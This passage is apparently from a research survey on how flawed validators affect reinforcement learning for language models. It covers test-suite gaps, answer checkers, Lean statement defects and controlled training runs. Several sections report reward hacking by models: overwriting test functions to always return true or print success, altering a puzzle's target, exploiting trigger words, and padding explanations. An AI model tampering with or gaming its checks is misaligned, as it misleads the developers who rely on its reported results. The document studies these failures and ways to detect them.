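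Repairing the tests was harder than finding the gaps. Rajan had a model write new tests to block the wrong patches, but 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result (61.9%) also rejected the developers' fix. Training with such a test would penalise correct patches. In a run without a check against the correct fix, a model acting as judge rated 7 of 8 vulnerable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. The first version of the study relied on the judge's verdicts and reported repairs on 9 of 11 tasks. In later work, Rajan counted a repair only if the correct fix passed the new test and the wrong patch failed it. By that standard, the method produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the SWE-agent-LM data.

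### Tests that reject correct fixes

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the opposite error in the same collection. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular implementation, and in another 18.8% they checked functions that were not specified in the issue. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue does not mention, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, so the rate for the whole collection is probably lower. Even if the other 362 tasks were flawless, about 16% of the collection would be affected.

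Zhang, Xu and colleagues looked for both kinds of error in SWE-Gym, another training collection. Two language models searched the tests for requirements that neither the issue nor the repository states. A suspected requirement was confirmed only if the tests rejected a model-written fix that followed the issue but differed in that detail. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had tests that rejected a reasonable fix. Adding the missing requirement to the issue raised a small model's successes on the repaired tasks by an average of 2.1 in eight attempts, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. This is good evidence that missing information, rather than task difficulty, caused many of the failures. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those the small model never solved had a test that rejected a reasonable fix, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved.

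Researchers examined 1,854 passing patches and classified 26.1% as wrong after finding an input on which the patch broke existing behaviour. They could not decide on another 37.3%. When two of the researchers read 15 of the patches classified as wrong, one agreed on 10 and the other on 12. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which supplies machine-checked specifications for SWE-bench Verified, similarly finds that around a quarter of patches that pass every hidden test are flawed.

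### Answer checkers and fuzzing

In mathematics, validators usually extract the final answer and compare it with a key using hand-written rules. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (*From Accuracy to Robustness*, 2025) tested three such validators on the answers of a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of the correct answers, and 78% on a harder dataset. They rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, which solve more of the problems with complicated answers.

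Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, audited checkers without a human judge by rewriting 4,990 known answers in ways that cannot alter their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Every rejection is therefore an error. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two were configurations of the same library, and in one of these, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the errors. Xin also made changes that turn a right answer into a wrong one. One checker allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted 10,001 in place of 10,000 and every other off-by-one answer at or above that size, though it rejected 1,001 in place of 1,000. Models do not produce all these variants equally often, so the percentages are not error rates for real training.

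*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tests validators by fuzzing, which means giving software many deliberately awkward inputs to find faults. Ray wrote permissive and strict validators for arithmetic answers, short Python functions and tool calls (structured requests that a model sends to other software), and ran both on the same generated outputs. A wrong output that the permissive validator accepts and the strict one rejects points to a missing check. For instance, the permissive arithmetic validator accepted the first number anywhere in the response, and the permissive code validator accepted programs that merely printed the expected result.

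The permissive validators accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. The strict ones accepted none. Ray planted the bugs, so these rates are weak evidence about validators in actual use, but adding the checks one at a time showed which mattered. Requiring a marked final answer cut the arithmetic rate from 83% to 23%. Adding a check for contradictory answers made no difference, and tightening the numerical tolerance then cut the rate to zero. For code, ignoring printed output and adding hidden tests were together enough to reach zero. Ray also ran a simple search over a fixed pool of responses, using only the permissive validators' rewards. The search found an accepted wrong response within four queries in all 100 arithmetic trials and all 100 tool-call trials.

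Ray also tried three open-source validators. One mathematics checker accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses. All 10 contained the right number but had no marked final answer, so they count as wrong only under Ray's stricter rule. A second mathematics checker accepted none, but it could parse only 76 of the 100 responses in the set, compared with 90 for the first. The third validator, for tool calls, accepted none of 80 bad calls because it could not parse any of them. A false-positive rate of zero therefore means little unless the auditor also reports how many outputs the validator could judge.

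Fuzzing can also start from correct outputs. Rajan corrupted the reference outputs of 40 scientific tasks in known ways, such as scaling numbers or shuffling rows, and 5 of the validators accepted a clearly wrong output. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value of each table, so it passed a table that was missing the location of every optimum. A model had attacked four of these five tasks and failed on all four.

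### What a proof checker certifies

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. A small core program, the kernel, verifies that a proof establishes its formal statement. Somebody has to translate the original problem into that statement, and the kernel cannot check whether the translation is correct. Some of Lean's conventions make mistakes easy. For example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero gives zero.

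Contradictory assumptions are especially troublesome because any conclusion follows from them. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals that had seemed faithful when translated back into ordinary language. A review of the proof showed that two of the statement's assumptions contradicted each other. The project now runs a check that replaces the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions are contradictory.

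Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems. The checks produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings that need human judgement, such as a division whose divisor might be zero, but 398 have mechanical proof of a defect, such as a counterexample or assumptions that nothing can satisfy. Half of the 398 are axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a model can "prove" the statement by citing it. Several of the 13 versions are copies or parts of the same benchmark, so neither total is a count of distinct faults.

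Defects in formal statements can lower scores as well as raise them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two theorem-proving models on 20 problems whose formal statements were unprovable, and neither model solved any. After the statements were corrected, one model solved three problems and the other solved two. In the ProofNet benchmark, some statements were weaker than the original problems, and pass rates fell after people repaired them. In GRPO training, an unprovable statement only wastes computing time, since every attempt fails. A statement that is too weak does more damage because the model is rewarded for proving something easier.

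The software around the kernel can fail too. In versions of Lean before 4.20, a bug in the `apply?` command could make Lean report success even though the theorem had not gone through the ordinary kernel check. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning, depended on this bug.

### The direction of error

| Validator | Good outputs rejected | Bad outputs accepted |
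|---|---|---|
| Rules for mathematical answers (Huang and colleagues) | 14% of correct answers | Under 1% of accepted answers |
| HumanEval's original tests (Liu, Xia and colleagues) | Not measured | About 14% of GPT-4's passing programs |
| SWE-bench Verified's tests (OpenAI; Rajan) | Flawed tests or descriptions in 59% of 138 hard tasks | Possible in 22% of 49 tasks with one attacker |
| SWE-Gym's tests (Zhang, Xu and colleagues) | Possible in 55% of tasks | 26% of passing patches |

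Answer-matching rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers, because a correct answer can be written in many forms and the rules cover only some of them. A wrong answer rarely matches the key by chance. With thin test suites, the more common error is accepting incorrect programs, since a program can be written in any style and only has to be right on a few inputs to pass.

Tests from real repositories make both errors. They accept some wrong solutions because they cover few inputs, and they reject some correct ones because they may require a particular function name or error message. We cannot tell from the last row which error is more common, because one figure counts tasks and the other counts patches. Who writes the validator also matters. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had language models write validators for agent tasks and found that these erred mainly by rejecting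 correct solutions, as Rajan's repair tests did.

### When the outputs change

An audit measures a validator's error rates on a fixed set of outputs, and those rates can change as training changes what the generator writes. Gupta and Joshi cite a validator that correctly rejected 68% of wrong outputs from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a stronger one. Accuracy on fixed outputs is also a poor guide to how easily a generator can exploit the validator. Huang and colleagues found that some language models fine-tuned to check answers were more accurate than untuned ones but easier to exploit during training.

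A small audit can easily miss rare tricks. Suppose one output in 1,000 contains a trick that fools the validator. A sample of 177 outputs, the size of the algebra audit, would miss it about 84% of the time. A training run of 80 steps with 128 rollouts each, like those of Zhang, Xu and colleagues, would produce it about ten times, even if training never made it more common.

Audits are more useful for showing which tasks may cause problems than how serious those problems will be. Zhang found that an audit requiring few resources, run on the untrained model's programs, predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs during training (rank correlation 0.80) but not how much harm those rewards would do.

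## Controlled training runs against flawed test suites and checkers

Audits cannot show how a validator's errors affect a generator, so researchers also run controlled training experiments. Usually a flawed validator supplies the reward, while a more reliable one scores the same rollouts without influencing training. If the reward rises while the reliable score stalls or falls, the gap shows how much of the apparent progress is false.

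To tell whether the flawed validator made the generator worse, researchers need a control run with the same model, tasks and number of steps, but with rewards from the reliable validator. The gap alone does not show this. Suppose a flawed run ends with a training reward of 0.95 and a true score of 0.70. If the control run also ends with a true score of 0.70, the flawed validator overstated the result by 0.25 but did not lower the true score. If the control run ends at 0.85, the flawed validator also lowered the true score by 0.15.

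### Gaps in an existing test suite

Zhang ran an experiment that Rajan had called for in an audit of software tasks, training Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks under two rewards. One set of runs used MBPP's original tests, about three per task, and the other used only the extra tests from the EvalPlus project, about 105 per task. Each set had five runs with different random seeds, and each run lasted 400 GRPO steps with eight rollouts per task and no drift penalty. Zhang then scored both sets of models on 292 held-out tasks using the extra tests. Before collecting the data, Zhang committed to counting the original tests as harmless if the loss from training on them was below 1.5 percentage points with 95% confidence.

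The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but on the held-out tasks the models trained on the extra tests finished only 0.20 points ahead, with an upper bound of 0.75. Experiments with deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct also stayed within the margin. Both sets of Qwen runs improved on the starting model by only 1.6 to 2.9 points, so the choice of test suite had little room to affect the results.

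About 15% of the rewarded programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Zhang checked all 2,821 of these and found that 47.57% were wrong, with a confidence interval from 36% to 61%. In most of the other cases, the extra tests were at fault or a correct program ran too slowly. In one task, the program must return the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string. The reference solution has a bug, so the extra tests require 0 for "Aaa" instead of 1. Zhang first estimated that 69% of the programs were wrong, but the figure fell as more defects like this were found. The same check gave 45% for the deepseek model and 63% for Llama, whose programs Zhang examined less thoroughly.

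### Selected errors or learned exploits

If training had taught the generator to exploit the gaps, false positives would have made up a growing share of the rewarded programs. In the Qwen runs, the share was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no detectable trend. Since 400 steps might be too few, Zhang also ran the other two models for 800 steps with three seeds each, and again found no growth. This is good evidence that the deepseek model did not learn to exploit the gaps, but the evidence for Llama is weaker because the test would have missed a rise of four percentage points about 63% of the time.

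Zhang then sampled programs from the untrained models and kept those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On 9 of 11 tasks with recurring false positives, these programs gave the same characteristic wrong output at least as often as the trained models' false positives did. On the task with the most false positives, the 55 programs Zhang had confirmed as wrong were all different, so training had not converged on one trick. A search of all the false positives found no signs of deliberate cheating, such as stored answers.

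In Zhang's interpretation, training selected mistakes the models already made and did not teach them new exploits. GRPO gives equal advantages to false positives and correct programs in the same group, so it favours false positives only in groups where every passing program is a false positive. This happened in 11.9% of the Qwen groups that contained a pass. In those groups, the suite rewarded only programs that the extra tests reject, but over 400 steps this did not make such programs more common.

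Zhang labels this analysis as exploratory, and it does not rule out some local damage. On the 47 held-out tasks where the original tests are known to accept wrong programs, the Qwen models trained on the extra tests scored 1.60 points higher. Five tasks accounted for most of that difference, and in the deepseek runs the models trained on the extra tests scored lower.

### Tasks with an exact true score

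Zhang had to decide case by case which programs were wrong. Two other studies avoided this by using tasks whose true score a program can compute exactly, and adding known flaws to the validator.

Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums of decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained for 500 steps with 256 rollouts per step, and repeated the main runs with three seeds. With a perfect checker, the Qwen model's accuracy rose from 20.6% to 85.6%. They then added rules that made the checker wrong in specific ways, such as accepting any response that contained a chosen word.

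In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) had a model explain the decisions of access-control policies. Each policy is an ordered list of rules that allows or blocks a request according to ten features, including the tool requested, the user's role and any earlier violations. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can check all of them and find which features determined a decision. A set of features is sufficient if their values determine the decision regardless of the other features' values.

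The true reward compares the features cited in an explanation with the smallest sufficient sets. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to at least one of these sets, and recall is the share of a smallest set that the explanation covers. The reward is the harmonic mean of the two, with deductions for excessive length and for naming the wrong decision. Arunkumar and colleagues started from a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B that scored 0.731 on 96 held-out cases, and trained it for 150 steps with each of several validators. Where the table gives two scores, they come from runs with different seeds.

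| Validator used in training | Flaw | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | No penalty for irrelevant features | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | No penalty for irrelevant features | 0.692 |
| Decision only | Ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Noisy, 5% | Misreads each feature at random | 0.821 |
| Noisy, 15% | Misreads each feature at random | 0.678, 0.648 |
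| Noisy, 30% | Misreads each feature at random | 0.641 |
| Grouped features | Treats similar features as one | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated policy | Lacks one rule | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model as judge | Sometimes misidentifies the cited features | 0.865 |

### When the reward stops teaching

The decision-only validator passes any explanation that names the right decision. The fine-tuned model already named it almost every time, so all the rollouts in a group usually received the same reward and their advantages were zero. In 137 of the 150 steps, the generator received no learning signal. Its training reward was a perfect 1.000, while its true score drifted from 0.731 to 0.714.

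A validator can also become uninformative during training. When Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept any answer within 10% of the right one, the generator soon learned to get close, and by about step 50 nearly all its wrong answers passed. The Qwen model ended at 69.2%. Another checker accepted every response containing the word "Certainly". The generator learned to start its solutions with that word, and better arithmetic then earned it little extra reward. It ended at 64.3%.

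A generator can still change when its reward is saturated. In a second implementation of the policy experiment, one decision-only run ended 0.094 below its control, about as large a loss as the sufficiency validator caused in that implementation. The loss was not visible in the training reward, which stayed close to perfect throughout.

### When the reward makes the generator worse

The sufficiency validator measures how far the cited features determine the decision. Adding a feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so a generator can get a full score by citing nearly every feature. The models in Arunkumar and colleagues learned to do this. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. One late explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. At the end of the first run, the average validator score on the held-out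 cases was 0.940, although the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The explanations got slightly shorter in words, so a check on length would have missed the padding.

The recall-only validator uses a different formula but also has no penalty for citing irrelevant features. It led to the same padding, with a validator score of 0.974 and a true score of 0.692. Such a penalty would address both cases.

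Egashira and colleagues found a more extreme contrast between two validators with almost the same flaw. The Qwen model's accuracy fell to 0.6% when the checker accepted any response containing "python", compared with 64.3% when it accepted any response containing "Certainly". OLMo ended at 2.0% and 54.3% respectively. Either word guaranteed a reward, and training reinforced the whole response that contained it. "Certainly!" introduced an ordinary, mostly correct worked solution. With "python", the model wrote a short program and then made up its output, so training reinforced the invented result too. For the sum above, it gave about −33.05 instead of 79.637.

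The conditional advantage described earlier captures this difference. Egashira and colleagues tested it with 51 three-word phrases as triggers, using one OLMo run for each. The phrase "reason step by" appeared in about 13% of the starting model's responses, and those responses tended to be worse than average. When the checker rewarded this phrase, the model ended up repeating its instructions and got 2% of the sums right. "To the result" was about as common but appeared in better responses, and accuracy in that run levelled off at 68%. "Let me verify" was rarer and appeared in worse responses. It faded during training, and the model reached 89% accuracy.

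Checkers with lower error rates sometimes did more damage. When the checker accepted approximate answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low, it made fewer errors at the start than when it accepted both, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. A likely reason is that the one-sided rule rewards consistent over- or underestimation.

Egashira and colleagues also tested how often they would need to use a perfect checker. Using it in one step in ten was enough that a run that would otherwise have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing the collapse with "python" required it in every second step, and developers who can run a perfect checker that often have much less need for the flawed validator. In most cases the model also kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

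### Flaws that cost less

Random errors did some harm, though less than "python". The noisy validator in the policy experiment misreads each of the ten features with a fixed probability. At 15%, it gets at least one feature wrong in 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%, of rollouts. The two runs at that rate ended at 0.678 and 0.648, about as low as the runs with padding. Unlike in the padding runs, the validator scored the explanations too low, so developers who relied on its score would not have mistaken the result for progress. In an earlier version of the experiment, which did not limit the size of each update, the same noise lowered the true score to 0.083.

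The arithmetic runs were more tolerant of noise. The Qwen model still reached 82.2% when the checker accepted half of all wrong answers at random. Systematic rejections also did little lasting harm. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic.

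Three of the flawed validators in the policy experiment, those with grouped features, an outdated policy or a language model as judge, produced results close to those of the exact validator. They often gave the wrong score but usually ranked explanations in the right order, and GRPO depends mostly on that order. Arunkumar and colleagues measured this before training by checking how often each validator ranked the worse of two explanations higher. The rate was 3% for the validator with grouped features, 21% for the sufficiency validator and 50%, no better than chance, for the decision-only validator.

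They had informally expected the model to exploit the judge, because the judge overrated the explanations at the start of training. But the judge's ranking error was only 9%, and its scores in the audit were slightly too low on average. The run matched the exact controls by the end. Since this was a single run with one judge, it is weak evidence about judges in general.

The size of the damage from padding is less certain than its direction. The original runs with the sufficiency validator ended 0.218 below the exact controls on average. Arunkumar and colleagues then rebuilt the experiment in different software and ran ten more comparisons with two models. The runs with the sufficiency validator ended below the control every time, but by only 0.017 to 0.096, and in three cases the difference was within two standard errors. Changes to numerical precision and the number of trainable weights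 did not explain the smaller effect.

### Cheating inherited from training data

Unlike the experiments described so far, the *Countdown-Code* environment lets the generator alter the validator. The generator receives the number puzzle and the test function as two files and returns edited versions of both.

The researchers trained eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When they applied reinforcement learning directly, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. The 3B model cheated by changing the puzzle. When asked to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, it calculated that 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 equals 175 and changed the target to 175. The other six became better at solving the puzzles.

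Developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's solutions before reinforcement learning, so the researchers did the same with the six honest models. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes altered the test when it couldn't find an answer. About 1.2% of the retained solutions, or fewer than 200, altered the test.

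After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. But during reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B began to cheat, peaking at 80% to 90% of rollouts. They also solved fewer puzzles honestly than before. The other four models cheated little or not at all, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96.3% of puzzles when it always chose the most likely next token. It nearly always cheated by replacing the test function with one that always returns true, a trick that also appears in o4-mini's solutions.

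Removing the dishonest example solutions gave the clearest evidence that they caused the cheating. When the researchers deleted them before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and repeated the same reinforcement learning, cheating stayed near zero and the model's true score reached about 0.78. They needed the separate arithmetic check only once, to filter a fixed set of solutions. The test alone could not have filtered out the dishonest solutions, because they had all passed it.

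Some of the models that resisted had been trained on too few examples. The researchers built smaller datasets of 2,000 solutions in which 5%, 10% or 20% were dishonest. Llama-3.2-3B, which had cheated on fewer than 20% of puzzles after the original fine-tuning, cheated on about 80% after training on any of the three. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% of puzzles with the 5% dataset and at roughly half with the other two.

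The cheating also carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval problems with up to three visible tests, the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions that cheated rose from 3% before any training to 38% afterwards. The cheating solutions mostly returned stored answers to the visible tests, which was not the cheating method the model had learned in training. A small language model classified the solutions, and its labels agreed fairly well with those of human reviewers.

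### Cheating that fails and then returns

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, observed models cheating without being given any dishonest examples. They trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems for 200 steps, with 16 rollouts for each of 16 problems per step. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing all the tests. The models could overwrite the function that runs the tests, although the prompt never suggested it.

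From the first training step, many rollouts tried to replace the tests. The replacements usually contained real checks that the model's own program failed, so these rollouts earned little reward. After about ten steps the models mostly stopped doing this and tried to solve the problems, but they seldom succeeded. From about step 25 they went back to overwriting the tests, this time with statements that print a message and cannot fail. Both models followed this pattern with all five seeds.

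By the end of training, Phi-4-mini tampered with the tests on 99.9% of new problems when it could. When Wu and Tang removed its access to the tests, it solved only 1.2% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for the same model trained without access. Llama tampered on 78.9% and solved 1.9% without access, compared with 6.8% for its control. Training with access therefore left both models much less able to solve the problems honestly.

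Models seem to return to cheating when they earn too few rewards for correct solutions. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept finding correct solutions and never went back to tampering, while Llama solved fewer problems and did go back. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to cheating. This second test is stronger because it changes how often correct solutions are rewarded without changing the problems.

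Their remedy uses the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They wrote pairs of sentences, one describing a shortcut and the other an honest approach, and averaged the difference in activations between the two. The result is a direction that points towards "shortcut". Each rollout gets a score according to how far its activations lie in that direction. If the score is $z$ standard deviations above the group's average, they multiply the reward by

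$$1 - \frac{2}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A successful cheat that would have earned 3.5 therefore gets about −1.6 when $z$ is 1. Rollouts with below-average scores keep their full reward.

The method reduced tampering from 99.9% to 24.9% for Phi-4-mini and from 78.9% to 15.1% for Llama. The share of problems solved without access rose to 12.0% and 5.1%. A penalty based on the verdict of another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reduced tampering nearly as much, to 31.6% and 23.6%. Wu and Tang chose the strength of their penalty using Phi-4-mini's results, so the Llama figures are the fairer test. They acknowledge that it would be simpler to deny the model access to the tests. Their method would be more useful for flaws that developers cannot fix by restricting access, but they did not test it on any.

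### Which errors a generator can exploit

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the kind of errors a validator makes determines whether training slows down, stalls or collapses, while the error rate determines how much is lost in each case. Random errors mostly slow learning, as the theory predicts. False positives that the generator can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse, sometimes even when they are rare at the start.

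The harm a flawed validator does can depend on the model being trained. The rule that accepted "python" destroyed the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base but had no effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which never wrote the word during training and so was never rewarded for it. Most models in *Countdown-Code* likewise did not learn to tamper on their own, but a small number of examples was enough to teach two of them. Being better at the task can even make exploitation easier. In the policy experiment, a weakly fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini lost 0.017 to the sufficiency validator, while a better fine-tuned version lost 0.087.

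Cheating also has to earn more reward than solving the task. When Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept wrong answers containing "python" only half the time, the generator did not exploit the rule and learned almost normally. A correct answer always earned the reward, so on average it earned about twice as much as a wrong answer containing "python". Wu and Tang's models could rarely solve the problems but could overwrite the tests every time, so cheating earned them more.

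Zhang's mild result is harder to fit into this account. Gupta and Joshi place the gaps in MBPP's tests among the errors that a generator cannot exploit, yet Zhang's models produced such false positives from the first steps. They seem to have lacked a way to produce them more often. Writing "python" works on every sum, and an overwritten test function accepts any program, so a success on one task makes the same trick more likely on all the others. A particular mistake in one MBPP task does not help on the others. This would explain why the false positives persisted without becoming more frequent, but none of the five studies varied how widely a trick works while holding everything else fixed.

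It is also unclear whether the models learned something new in the more severe cases. The move from real checks to print statements looks like a learned exploit, but the untrained models may have occasionally written such statements, in which case training only made them more common. Zhang points out that the studies of tampering did not check this by sampling the starting model on the same tasks. The distinction matters because developers could find existing tricks by sampling a model before training, but would have to watch for new ones throughout training.

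### A narrow range of models and tasks

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a generator, 44 used a Qwen model. All five studies described here also used one in at least some experiments. This could distort the results, because models from different families respond differently to the same reward. In one experiment that the survey cites, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. A Qwen model's improvement under a flawed validator therefore does not prove that it learned anything from the validator's feedback.

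The generators are also small. Few in the survey have more than 32 billion parameters, and most in these five studies have between 1 and 8 billion. The main exception is a run by Egashira and colleagues with OLMo3-32B, which showed the same delays, plateaus and collapse over 250 steps. Several other central results in the survey come from one seed, or from one generator paired with one judge.

Most of the tasks are mathematical, and the ones described here take a single response. Gupta and Joshi searched work published up to September 2026 and found audits of validator errors in long tasks where an agent uses tools, but no training studies. Such tasks give a generator more ways to influence its validator, and their true scores are much harder to compute than the answer to an arithmetic problem.

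## Experiments with static analysers as feedback

Test suites usually don't check whether a program has security flaws or is hard to maintain. Static analysers can detect some of these problems with little computation, and researchers have used their alerts both as a reward during training and as feedback to a trained model while it writes code.

### From an alert to a reward

SQL injection is an attack on programs that query databases in SQL. Suppose a hotel website builds a query by adding a visitor's maximum price to the end of the text `SELECT * FROM rooms WHERE price <`. A visitor who types `0 OR 1=1` makes the query's condition always true, so the database returns every room. A visitor could use the same method to get other guests' details. The usual protection is a parameterised query, which has a placeholder for the visitor's input and passes the input separately, so that the database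 treats it only as a value.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, built a detector for this weakness and 17 others. It first rewrites the program so that each variable is assigned a value only once, which makes a value's origin easier to trace. It then marks where user input enters (the sources) and where the program calls the database (the sinks), and raises an alert if it finds a path from a source to a sink along which nothing makes the input safe. A program scores 1 if the detector finds no weakness and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues designed the detector to miss as few weaknesses as possible, even if that meant more false alarms, but it relies on rules of thumb to recognise safe handling.

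They used MyPy, a type checker for Python, to measure maintainability. In one of their examples, a function converts temperatures but declares the temperature as text, so MyPy reports that the program divides text by a number. It also reports that the function has no declared return type. Either alert alone reduces the score to 0, although the missing return type is a much smaller fault.

Linters, which look for common mistakes and poor style, can give a finer score. The linter Pylint rates a program out of ten. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) divided that rating by ten to get a reward between 0 and 1.

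### REAL and the empty program

The training method of Yao and colleagues, REAL, combines the detector with unit tests:

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{quality}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{function}}$$

Here $r_{\text{quality}}$ is the detector's output, $r_{\text{function}}$ is the share of unit tests that the program passes, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. A program that does not run gets −1.

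They added the tests after some early runs in which the quality score was the only reward and the model learned to return empty code or comments, which cannot trigger an alert. This false positive can be exploited on every task, like the word "python" in the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues.

Combining analyser and test results in the reward reduces the incentive to write stubs that merely avoid alerts. With equal weights, a stub that runs, triggers no alert and fails every test earns 0.5, as does a program that passes every test but allows SQL injection. A program with no alerts that passes 60% of the tests earns 0.8, so the generator earns more by attempting the task, provided that its attempts run.

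Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on three sets of tasks. SecCodePLT+ covers various security weaknesses, SafeSQL consists of database queries, and APPS+ contains algorithmic problems that they checked with MyPy. They also trained models on each half of the reward alone. The table shows how the largest model did on new SafeSQL tasks and how the smallest did on new APPS+ tasks.

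| Model and tasks | Reward | Passes all tests | No alerts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, SafeSQL | Before training | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| 7B, SafeSQL | Tests only | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| 7B, SafeSQL | Detector only | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| 7B, SafeSQL | Both (REAL) | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |
| 0.5B, APPS+ | Before training | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% |
| 0.5B, APPS+ | Tests only | 25.1% | 17.3% | 7.5% |
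| 0.5B, APPS+ | MyPy only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% |
| 0.5B, APPS+ | Both (REAL) | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% |

The second row is the best argument for using an analyser. Training on tests alone made the 7B model much better at returning the right rooms, but the share of its programs that triggered an alert rose from about one in eight to nearly all. This could happen because the tests did not penalise unsafe queries.

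Training on the analyser alone harmed the smallest model most. Its pass rate on APPS+ fell from 19.7% to 4.4%, while the 7B model's fell only from 59.0% to 56.5%. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving the quality of AI-written code, also reports that analyser-only rewards push models towards short or empty programs.

### Grading with the training instrument

Kadam points out that Yao and colleagues measured quality in the "No alerts" column with the same detectors that had supplied the reward. If a model had learned to write unsafe code that the detectors miss, its score would have risen just the same.

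REAL is trained on the same detector that grades it, which matters most on SecCodePLT+. There, a 7B model trained to imitate safe example solutions passed the tests on 86.6% of tasks, compared with 75.6% for REAL. REAL leads only when the detector's verdict is also counted, by 61.6% to 46.3%. The same problem affects a comparison of two training rewards, the detector and a set of security tests. The model trained on the detector had no alerts on 82.9% of tasks and the one trained on security tests had none on 47.0%, but the detector graded both. REAL's results on SafeSQL and APPS+ are more convincing because it also passed more tests than the imitating model on those benchmarks.

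As with REAL, several of the ten training methods that Kadam singles out as most cited or most successful have reported gains that were measured with the tool used to train them. In one of the others, the language model that judged the results had also labelled the training data. Kadam recommends both making any quality reward depend on passing tests and evaluating with a different tool from the one used in training, but finds that few studies do both.

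Kadam also ran an experiment with both safeguards, training two Gemma 4 models with GRPO. The reward, modelled on REAL's, required a program to pass its tests and have no analyser findings. Each trained model then wrote four programs per task, and a ranking based on tests and analysers picked one. The original models went through the same selection, so any difference came from the training. The trained models' programs had 6.3 and 6.7 fewer maintainability issues per thousand lines, a reduction of about a third. The analyser that counted these issues takes in reports from the analysers used for ranking.

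Kadam then used four measures that do not depend on those analysers: code complexity, a language model's assessment, and two security benchmarks that run tests or attacks. The trained model was detectably better in one of the eight comparisons across the two models, the one using the language model's assessment. The security benchmarks could have missed a gain of several points, so the reward may have had some benefit, but any benefit was much smaller than the drop in alerts would suggest.

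Kadam found a similar result in a wider comparison, which tested on one model 29 published techniques for improving security, including prompts, repair loops and training methods. Compared with sampling several programs and picking the best, 23 of the techniques produced fewer alerts from a rule-based detector, but only 6 produced a larger share of programs that were both working and secure. The difference is large, although these counts don't account for statistical uncertainty.

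### Alerts while the model is writing

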